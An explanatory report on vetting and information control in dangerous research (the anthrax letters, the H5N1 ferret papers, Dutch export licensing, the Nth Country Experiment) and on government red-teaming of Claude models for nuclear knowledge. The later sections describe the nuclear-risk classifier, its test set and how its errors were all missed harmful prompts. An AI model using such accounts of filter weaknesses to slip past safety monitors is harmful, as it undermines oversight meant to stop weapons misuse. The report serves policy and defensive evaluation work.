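In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case* reports 22 infections and five deaths. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, had sent the spores and acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court ever tested the evidence.

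Ivins had worked at the institute since 1980 and held a Secret clearance. He was an anthrax specialist and looked after RMR-1029, a flask of spores that the FBI later linked to the letters. The FBI's security risk assessment did not yet exist when the letters were mailed, but Ivins had already undergone vetting that was nominally more thorough. Investigators had checked his background, he had to disclose his medical history on a form every year, and he had signed waivers that let the Army see his medical records.

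In 2009 the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorized a panel to study Ivins's psychiatric records and what could be learned from them. *Panel*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News the day the review came out in 2011, reports that Ivins had a long history of psychiatric problems and didn't disclose it on the yearly forms. He gave background investigators some clues, but they didn't follow up. Nobody used the waivers to get his records. According to the panel's report, quoted by Good Morning America, information about his disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record". The panel concluded that the signs should have kept him from working with anthrax.

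The panel knew that the FBI blamed Ivins, and it could not question him because he had died. Someone who knows that a man is suspected of murder will probably find his old psychiatric notes more ominous than a security officer would have in 1990. The Justice Department had requested the review, according to CBS News, and two of the nine panel members were officials of the Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered.

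There are also doubts about whether Ivins sent the letters. The FBI had used genetic tests to connect the spores in the letters to his flask, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review that work. In 2011 the academy's committee found that the FBI had overstated the strength of the genetic evidence and that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. emptywheel (2011), a blog that followed the case, reproduces a passage explaining that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder. If the spores descended from it, someone had grown at least one new batch and purified it. Several members of Congress argued that Ivins could not have been solely responsible.

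The committee did not clear Ivins, and the FBI also relied on evidence other than genetics. But doubts about his guilt limit what the case can prove about vetting. If he was guilty, a man with a clearance and decades of trusted service carried out the deadliest biological attack in US history, and better screening might have prevented it. The panel's criticism of the screeners holds even if he was innocent, because they gave him access to anthrax for decades without reading records that he had agreed to show them.

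The FBI check that Congress introduced afterwards probably wouldn't have stopped him. He had no disqualifying conviction, and the law does not bar people for seeing a psychiatrist. He kept working with anthrax for several years after the check became compulsory. A search of official databases is poorly suited to finding a respected employee whose problems appear only in his medical file.

### Reliability programs and Tier 1 suitability

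The obvious response was to keep monitoring people after they had passed vetting. The US military already did this with nuclear weapons staff through its personnel reliability program, which lets supervisors suspend someone over a new prescription or a troubled marriage. After the anthrax investigation, the Army set up a similar "biosurety" program for its pathogen laboratories. Two expert groups then considered whether every such laboratory in the country should have one.

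The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended against a national program in 2009. It found too little evidence that such programs reduce insider threats to justify the considerable burden on laboratories, and it worried about unintended damage to research. It preferred to strengthen laboratories' existing practices. The board also wanted the government to shorten the list of agents or divide it by risk because, as Morse explains, the same controls applied to every agent and made the less dangerous ones hard to study.

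A National Academies committee came to similar conclusions that year. It supported keeping the FBI check but wanted barred scientists who appealed to be able to explain the circumstances as well as point out factual errors. It trusted laboratory leaders and colleagues, who see a person every day, more than further formal screening.

Both groups rightly pointed out that attacks by laboratory insiders are too rare for anyone to check which warning signs predict them. A psychological test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless people would flag about 89 of the 8,902 people who had approval in 2024, yet the country has had perhaps one such attacker in several decades. Scientists who expected to be flagged might also avoid treatment, which would make the laboratory less safe.

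In July 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which created Tier 1. The order describes productive research on these agents as essential to national security and calls for security measures that balance effectiveness against harm to legitimate work. In 2011, the biosecurity board made recommendations on hiring, employment practices and awareness of biosecurity. Rules from 2012 then required everyone with access to a Tier 1 agent to undergo a suitability assessment in addition to the FBI check. At the end of 2024, this requirement applied to 119 of the 230 registered organizations.

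In a suitability assessment, the laboratory judges whether someone is reliable before giving her access, and keeps monitoring her afterwards. It must have a procedure for staff to report their own problems and their colleagues'. For example, a technician should report that she has started a medicine that makes her drowsy, and a colleague who has seen her leave a freezer unlocked twice should report that. Laboratories must also enroll these staff in an occupational health program, brief them every year on spotting insider threats, and restrict who may enter outside normal hours.

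The CDC offers recommendations, but the government doesn't set a single standard for passing. Each organization designs its own program around its conditions, so two universities could reach different decisions about the same person. Universities must still follow other federal and state laws, including employment and privacy law when they ask about someone's health. People in a small laboratory might be reluctant to suspend their only expert on a virus or to report a friend.

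An AI evaluation organization could copy most of this without any new law. It could interview evaluators and ask about conflicts of interest before giving them access to a model with its safeguards off. It could also name someone for colleagues to tell if a tester started making odd requests or copying transcripts. Contractors who work alone at home for a few weeks would be harder to monitor because no colleague sees them. Even with Ivins working in its own building for about two decades before the anthrax letters, the Army missed what was in his file.

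### What happened to research after the laws

Many scientists disliked the new rules, and a few prominent ones announced that they would stop working with select agents. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tested whether the laws had measurably damaged research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, and used the author lists to see who was entering the field and which institutions worked together.

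The number of papers went up, and so did the number of authors and of institutions working together. Funding for biodefense had grown enormously after the attacks, however, so the team also compared papers with money. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent. Morse gives the results:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after, as a multiple of before |
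|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

A paper on *Klebsiella* also became about one and a half times as expensive, so something other than the laws was raising costs in microbiology. If the cost of regulated research would have risen by the same factor without the laws, the unexplained increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and a fairly modest 1.5 times for Ebola.

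Even the unexplained part can't all be due to the laws. The study didn't account for the type of research funded. Vaccine development and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive and produce few papers, and the government wanted more of both after 2001. Laboratory animals had also become more expensive. A sudden increase in funding may also buy less research per dollar because the supply of trained people is limited. The Scientist reported the anthrax figures under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which overstates what the data show.

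Collaboration with foreign partners declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. Many new scientists entered the field after 2002 and then left, though Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. Most scientists the team interviewed by phone said that collaboration had increased and that the laws had not broken up their partnerships, but they complained that collaborating had become slower and more tedious, particularly when they needed to send samples abroad or get a visitor into the laboratory.

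When surveyed in 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 percent said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money. A 2006 study found that the main complaints were about cost, bureaucracy, counting samples and barriers to working with foreigners. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, a 2012 study of the highest-containment laboratories, reports that government agencies had added their own stricter programs to the national rules.

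Very few of these complaints concern the background check. The laws introduced vetting along with alarms, inventories, inspections and permits for every shipment, so Dias and colleagues could not separate the cost of checking people from that of everything else. Their figures therefore don't show that FBI checks make research several times more expensive. AI evaluators have no vials to count or ship, so they would avoid many of the burdens that pathogen researchers resent most.

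Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company later hired to test its chatbot, argued in 2010 that the rules may give a false sense of security about many select agents. A person with some training can isolate these agents from soil or animals without access to a registered laboratory. They accepted that controls help with smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and with viruses that are hard to find there. The same objection applies to AI evaluations when the model is already public, since someone who wants its answers can ask it directly. It has less force for an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which outsiders can't use.

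Researchers seem to have become more accepting of the rules over time. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. The sample would not have included scientists who had already quit, so the survey probably overstates support. Many of those who remained still feared that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers.

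## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The select agent rules control who may handle a dangerous virus, but in 2011 the US government also had to decide who could read about one. Two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and both wanted to publish their methods. Officials considered letting everyone read a summary while giving the hazardous details only to approved readers. An AI evaluator might similarly suggest publishing a finding and sharing the transcript behind it only with approved readers.

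### The advice to withhold

H5N1 bird flu had rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those with confirmed infections had died. Some scientists already suspected that the true death rate was lower. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Flu researchers often use ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some ways. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each found that relatively few genetic changes let the virus pass between ferrets through the air. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

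Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences. He said nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a laboratory rule, and that Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Checks on laboratories and their staff did not determine what a trusted scientist could publish.

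The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had opposed a national reliability program in 2009, to review the papers. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced the recommendation on December 20, 2011. The advice was not binding, but the health department agreed with it and passed it on to the researchers and journals. NIH added that the government was working on a way to give people with "a legitimate need" secure access to the omitted details. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

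Board members explained their reasoning in *Science* the following month. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to the one nuclear physicists faced in the 1940s. David Relman, who later tested a chatbot for an AI company, was one of the signatories.

The researchers and journals cooperated reluctantly. CIDRAP News, published by an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that the team publishing in *Science* submitted a revised version despite disagreeing with the board. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, recognized the board's motives but stressed that public health depended on the full details of flu research. On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other flu scientists announced that they would suspend such experiments for 60 days.

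### The meeting in Geneva

At the request of the Dutch and US governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to meet in Geneva on February 16 and 17. They included the two lead researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The participants read, under tight security, the full papers and the versions with details removed.

The group preferred full publication because laboratories that monitor the virus in birds and people could look for the same genetic changes, and vaccine developers might also benefit. It wanted the journals to wait until officials had reviewed the safety of the research and explained its purpose to the public. It agreed that publishing only part of the papers was not workable.

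Security experts had little say in this. In a Dutch lower house debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), a member called Gerbrands complained that virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers, had dominated the meeting. She had a point, since Fouchier and Kawaoka were helping to decide what happened to their own papers. But the practical objections to a list of approved readers would have been just as serious coming from security experts.

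### Why nobody built the list of approved readers

The Geneva participants asked who would run the scheme, what criteria readers would have to meet, how to send them the details securely and whether the details would stay confidential, but they had no good answers.

No organization had clear authority to choose the readers. An American agency had paid for the work, but one of the laboratories was Dutch, and many of the scientists who needed the results lived in countries with H5N1 outbreaks. Edith Schippers, the Dutch health minister, told parliament that her country had no board of its own and that she felt uneasy relying on an American one. She wanted an international body, preferably a global one, but nobody had settled who would sit on it.

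Choosing who could read the details was also diplomatically sensitive. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. The Rotterdam and Wisconsin researchers had received samples through WHO's network. If an American office had refused the details to a laboratory in a country that supplied viruses, that country might have questioned whether to keep supplying them.

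"Legitimate need" was a vague criterion. It could cover a poultry-testing laboratory, a vaccine company or a health ministry deciding what to stockpile. A genuine need also doesn't prove that someone is trustworthy. The FBI's check on pathogen workers would have been little use in vetting a technician in Hanoi. Each country could have vetted its own readers, but then the secret would have been only as safe as the most careless country's checks.

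Even a well-chosen list might not have kept the details secret. The laboratories had used familiar methods, and some Geneva participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Withholding the details would therefore have hindered beginners more than experts. Anyone could also have learned from the published summary that the experiment could work.

The law presented further problems. The Geneva group blamed the complexity of national and international legislation, and the biosecurity board said many of the unresolved questions were legal, but neither specified the laws. European export control was certainly one difficulty. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports Schippers's view that anyone sending the detailed information outside the European Union needed a permit. Emailing it from Rotterdam to an approved reader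 in Vietnam would presumably have required one.

US export rules generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so an agreement to keep details secret could have removed that exemption. If a federal agency had held the restricted details, anyone could have requested them under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would have needed a specific legal ground to refuse. Classifying the details could have provided one, but it would have excluded most of the foreign scientists the plan was meant to help.

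The Geneva group thought a sharing scheme might be useful in future but could not be ready in time for these papers. Controlled reading had worked for 22 people in Geneva, but under the plan it would have to work for scattered laboratories over many years. AI evaluators will often have an easier task, because the developer and a few government offices may be the only readers who need a full transcript. The evaluators can agree on those readers before testing starts, whereas the bird flu researchers had already finished their experiments when officials began looking for a system.

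### The board changes its advice

The biosecurity board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of both papers. It questioned the researchers, saw unpublished data about the virus in nature and received a classified briefing. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific clarifications.

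The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the balance of risks:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | It didn't appear so, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the altered viruses seemed to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original |
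| Would the details help surveillance? | They might improve monitoring, risk assessment and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow |
| What would withholding them do? | It could damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning needs | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of sharing this information were unlikely to come quickly |

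Neither side thought scientists should publish everything. The majority said Fouchier's paper should not include a recipe for a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne in mammals. The minority also worried that scientists would concentrate on the laboratory mutations and miss more important ones in nature.

Outsiders couldn't fully check why the board had abandoned its unanimous advice of three months earlier, because some of the new evidence was secret. The revisions may have shown that the viruses were less dangerous than the board first thought. The board may also have seen that withholding the details would keep them from surveillance laboratories too, because there was no way to share them selectively. Both sides still wanted the government to create a sharing scheme, and the board urged the government to act quickly because the board expected more findings of this kind.

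On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) gives the publication dates as May 2 for Kawaoka's paper and June 22 for Fouchier's.

### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. A 2009 European Union regulation requires licenses to export certain items with both civilian and weapons uses, and it covers technical information as well as objects. Its list of pathogens included highly pathogenic bird flu. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* was an export. Fouchier planned to publish without a license, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied for one under protest.

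The government then held a meeting of thirty experts in The Hague on April 23. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012), a letter from the minister responsible for exports, the guests included representatives of both journals and of Indonesia, Vietnam and Japan. The minister granted the license on April 27.

The license probably explains only part of the seven-week gap between the two papers, although the European Society for Virology blames it for the gap. The license arrived before Kawaoka's paper came out, and the American board had asked Fouchier for further changes.

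Erasmus Medical Center sued to overturn the requirement. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) summarizes the case. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Erasmus argued that Fouchier was doing basic research, because he was trying to understand how the virus spreads between mammals, and that his methods were well known. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that exemptions had to be interpreted strictly and that scientists couldn't decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

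Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, found it odd to apply rules meant for physical goods to experiments in a manuscript. Fouchier warned that hundreds of European papers a year would need licenses. He also noted that H7N9, a bird flu virus that had recently killed 43 people in China, was not on the list, so the ruling would not affect his plans to study it. The rule could therefore require a license for a harmless paper about a listed virus but not for a dangerous paper about a new one.

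In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether Fouchier's work was basic research or whether the government could demand a license. The court said there had been no case for the lower court to hear because Erasmus already had the license. The Dutch government nevertheless believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach.

Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed they still had to apply for a license, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. He thought a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no license, even though readers around the world could see it within minutes. The Dutch academy proposed a permanent commission to advise scientists on such cases, but the government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that those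 offices were not independent.

### How the predictions turned out

There is no publicly known case of someone using the papers to make a weapon. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the minority wrong, because they said only that the paper would make misuse possible, not that an attack would follow. Few people have both the skill and the desire to carry out such an attack. In the Dutch debate, the Socialist member Van Gerven argued that anyone copying the work would need specialized knowledge and equipment, and he cited a virologist who said an amateur couldn't do it in an afternoon. If Van Gerven was right, years would probably pass without an attack whether or not the details help an expert.

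The predicted benefits are difficult to assess too. Surveillance laboratories have been able to use the full details since 2012, but there is no clear public example of anyone using them to stop a pandemic. H5N1 is not known to have begun spreading easily between people, so the warning system that the majority hoped to improve has not been tested in the situation that matters most. Smaller benefits, such as better choices of which strains to study, would be hard to trace to the two papers.

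Because the papers were published in full, nobody could test the predictions about whether countries would stop sharing viruses if the United States withheld the details, or how quickly other scientists would fill the gaps in a redacted paper. The board's expectation that the problem would return influenced its later work, which included a *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*.

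## Nuclear weapons tests of Claude by cleared government staff

The United States has a secrecy law for nuclear weapons, but it had none for bird flu research, so officials had to improvise in 2012. When the AI company Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear bomb, it went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts have clearances and already know the secrets that a model might reveal.

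### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

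Most US secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as secret until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. This is why people call it "born classified". The director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help a foreign government or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

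The rules presume that basic physics, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. An uncleared evaluator can therefore test a model on much of nuclear science, but problems arise when its answers come close to describing a working weapon.

Suppose an uncleared physicist gets a confident, specific answer about nuclear weapons from a model. Her textbooks don't settle whether it is right, and she can't test a weapon to check. A virologist with a similar problem could ask her colleagues, but a friend at a weapons laboratory can't help the physicist. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in published sources. That rule concerns published material, but a private comment on an unpublished answer could reveal a secret just as easily.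 Even saying that the answer is wrong would help someone narrow down the possibilities.

The physicist might also have to worry about keeping the answer. The Energy Department can classify information that private people produced without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do this, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which needn't reveal details. It is unclear how this power would apply to text that a company's software generated for a customer. If the model had only repeated common knowledge, officials would have little reason to classify the answer. But a leak doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data, so an answer could still be secret after appearing on a website.

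A cleared tester can judge Claude's answers but has to be careful with her notes. If she copies possible Restricted Data from a public source into a document, a trained reviewer must check the document. Her marks could be more sensitive than the answers, because if she ticks the four correct answers on a page of twenty, anyone who reads the page learns which four are correct.

### Claude in a top-secret environment

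Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed nobody had put such an advanced model in a top-secret environment before. The pilot program was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

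Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the tests were still going on in November, so the final results came too late to influence the release. Long waits for clearances can't explain the timing, because the testers already had theirs.

Claude was tested in a secure government environment, where a weapons expert could presumably ask pointed questions and keep the replies without Anthropic seeing either. Typing the same questions into the public version would have shown Anthropic which details the government considered important. The tests also didn't require Anthropic's own staff to learn any weapons secrets.

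It is less clear what the testers could type into Claude. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret and Restricted Data, also built with Amazon. A spokesperson said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that it was the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for this kind of data. An earlier system could have had a narrower approval, so the testers in 2024 may have been able to enter Restricted Data. They may instead have asked unclassified questions and compared the answers with what they knew. This would have been simpler, but it wouldn't have shown what Claude could do for someone who already had part of a secret design.

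### From secret knowledge to a filter

After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard: a classifier, or program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

Anthropic says NNSA gave it a list of risk indicators based on the tests, written "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with the company's team. Anthropic also offered to help other AI companies build similar classifiers, so the list was probably sensitive but unclassified.

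An expert can often identify worrying questions without revealing the answers. Bank cashiers, for example, can be told to report anyone who asks when the guards change shifts, without knowing the schedule themselves. NNSA's cleared staff used this approach to share some of their judgment with engineers who weren't allowed to see the underlying secrets. Their list of worrying questions still needed protection because it hinted at which subjects concerned the government.

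NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, from which Anthropic generated a larger set, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the set contained more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

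### What 96 percent accuracy means

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones by mistake and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These three figures fit together only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. For example, a set of 316 prompts with the following results would produce all three:

| Type of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
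|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Every error was therefore a harmful prompt that the tool labeled harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported that the tool had mislabeled harmless conversations as harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

The lack of false alarms on 85 harmless prompts is only limited evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have nearly a one in five chance of getting all 85 right. That error rate would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where almost everyone asking about nuclear subjects is a student, an engineer or someone following the news. Out of 10,000 such conversations, perhaps ten would be harmful. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those and raise about 200 false alarms.

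The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic started using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some discussions of Middle East events that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms there were.

The most convincing evidence came from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were trying to get harmful answers out of Claude and didn't know that the company had switched the classifier on. The classifier flagged their prompts. This was closer to a real attempt at misuse than the invented test set, though Anthropic gives no numbers here either. Harmful conversations that the classifier misses are hard to count because they don't produce an alert.

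The test also wasn't fully independent. NNSA supplied the indicators and example prompts, then judged the results. The 96 percent score therefore measures how closely the classifier matched NNSA's opinion of prompts Anthropic had invented. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final score came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. But NNSA's opinion is probably the best standard available to a private company, and Anthropic called the results preliminary.

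A more basic objection is that a classifier's score doesn't show whether Claude had any dangerous knowledge. Anthropic had no access to secret weapon designs, so it couldn't have trained Claude on them except by accident. A skeptic might expect mostly guesswork about weapons from a model trained only on public sources. The US government had studied a similar question with people sixty years earlier.

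### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. Analysts called the next country to get nuclear weapons the "Nth country". Livermore assigned the design to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished physics doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden, another new physicist, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

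Under the rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could use any unclassified source and ask for help with calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. They put in about three years of work between them, much of it part-time.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, the physicists nevertheless held Q clearances, which the US nuclear authorities grant for access to weapons secrets. They weren't allowed to read Livermore's secrets, but they needed clearances because the rules treated anything they deduced from public sources as potentially secret. For the same reason, they recorded their progress in classified notebooks.

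The physicists and a committee of laboratory staff exchanged technical questions and answers in writing. The committee pretended to be the imaginary country's engineers and reported the results of experiments that nobody had carried out. Frank, who coordinated the questions, wanted to prevent hints from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Communicating in writing made the work harder than it would have been in a real weapons program. The physicists spent a long time wording their requests, and early on they put some off because they didn't want to look foolish.

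Some hints got through anyway. Someone once sent out notices for a talk before its subject was declassified, and the physicists inferred from a secretary's rush to collect them that the subject was important. They also wondered about an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk, probably because the desk was in a weapons laboratory, but they never asked him about it. Dobson remarked that none of the comments they overheard would have counted as leaks if they had come from people who knew nothing about bombs.

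An AI company faces much the same difficulty when it discusses a model's answers with cleared experts. If an expert suddenly stops talking or asks the company to delete a particular transcript, the company may learn that the model got something right. Written reports reduce this risk but make it harder for the company to ask follow-up questions.

### Whether the design would have worked

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, and the laboratory assessed it in a "hypothetical test" the following April. They didn't find out whether it could work until after their final briefing at Livermore, when, according to Dobson, Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been roughly as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

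Two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more cautious. Their calculations, which used computer codes the young physicists didn't have, disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers. They concluded that the physicists had no good reason to be confident about the size of the explosion. The Nuclear Museum cites this critique as a reason to doubt the experiment's success. But a bomb could work and still be much weaker or stronger than its designers expected, so Frank and the two critics may both have been right.

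The critique shows the value of cleared graders, because only people inside the laboratory could compare the design with the laboratory's secret codes. An uncleared physicist could still have looked for mistakes in the equations. Much of the critique is still redacted, so outsiders can tell that the experts disagreed but not who had the better argument.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the report caused a stir when it became public because it seemed to show that there were essentially no secrets left in bomb design. The experiment was narrower, because its rules let the physicists assume that they could get any material in any shape, which removed the hardest part of building a bomb. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans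 with physics doctorates.

The result still weakens the objection that a model trained on public sources can't provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The physicists also had only public sources, and they produced a design that worried weapons experts. A model could help someone do the same if it can reason as well as they did and avoid serious mistakes. That person would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a factory and skilled staff. If an evaluator found that a model could describe a workable design, the finding would be serious, but it would not mean that the model's users could build the weapon.

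### What happened to the report

Livermore kept nearly all of the report secret. Frank told audiences that two facts were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Everything else was Secret Restricted Data. Dobson and Selden spent months giving briefings in the style of a television news program to officials at the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and other agencies. The State Department warned the staff it invited that they would need a clearance for weapons design information.

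The Energy Department released part of the report in 1995 after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Reviewers had removed the main conclusions, most of the design, the technical appendices and the bibliography, although the books and papers it listed were public. Removing the bibliography was reasonable because a list of the few useful publications among thousands would save a bomb designer a lot of time. The same reasoning applies to a transcript in which an AI model has picked out the useful facts from public sources.

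In January 2025, the Archive published a second report on the experiment, with even more of the text redacted. The Archive thinks the reviewers probably redacted too much, since they seem to have withheld facts that the government had already released in the first report. It has appealed. Nearly sixty years after the experiment ended, outsiders still have to rely on the government's account of most of what happened.

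### What outsiders must take on trust

The public knows even less about the tests of Claude. Anthropic didn't disclose the pilot's findings in 2024, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. In 2025 it offered to share the method for building the classifier. Anthropic didn't say in its account of the classifier how many people tested Claude, what they asked or how often Claude was right. It also didn't give even a one-line verdict on whether Claude could have helped someone design a bomb, as Livermore did about its three physicists.

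Publishing a short verdict would probably do little harm, as long as it didn't reveal which answers were correct. But it would be less useful than it sounds, because readers couldn't tell whether the testers had spent two days or six months trying to get dangerous answers. NNSA could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the general subjects they covered without revealing weapons secrets. It might hesitate to say that a particular model had performed well, because attackers would then know which one to try.

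The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that companies publish much more about biology. The institute is a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety work, and its paper lists ten types of published test for Claude Opus 4, a later model. Nearly all of them are biological. The list covers only biology and chemistry, so the absence of nuclear tests doesn't mean Anthropic ran none. But the list does show that a company can describe its biological tests in some detail without NNSA's permission.

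Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on some unclassified tests as well. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported for two newer models, partly because those results depended on the company's internal testing systems. Anthropic could fix that by giving researchers more access, but it couldn't do so for the nuclear tests because the government decides who may see Restricted Data.

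NNSA's involvement makes the claims about the classifier more believable, because the agency checked the labels, doesn't sell Claude, and would suffer if a terrorist used it to build a bomb. But the Energy Department was also one of Anthropic's customers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available throughout Livermore, one of the department's national laboratories. There is no sign that this affected the tests, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

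A second cleared team could check the first, as Eby and Germain did at Livermore. Its members could read the transcripts and publish a short statement saying whether they agreed with the first team's findings. Ideally, they would come from a different laboratory and report to someone other than the officials who ran the original tests. This would cost more and take longer, but it wouldn't require the government to reveal any secrets.

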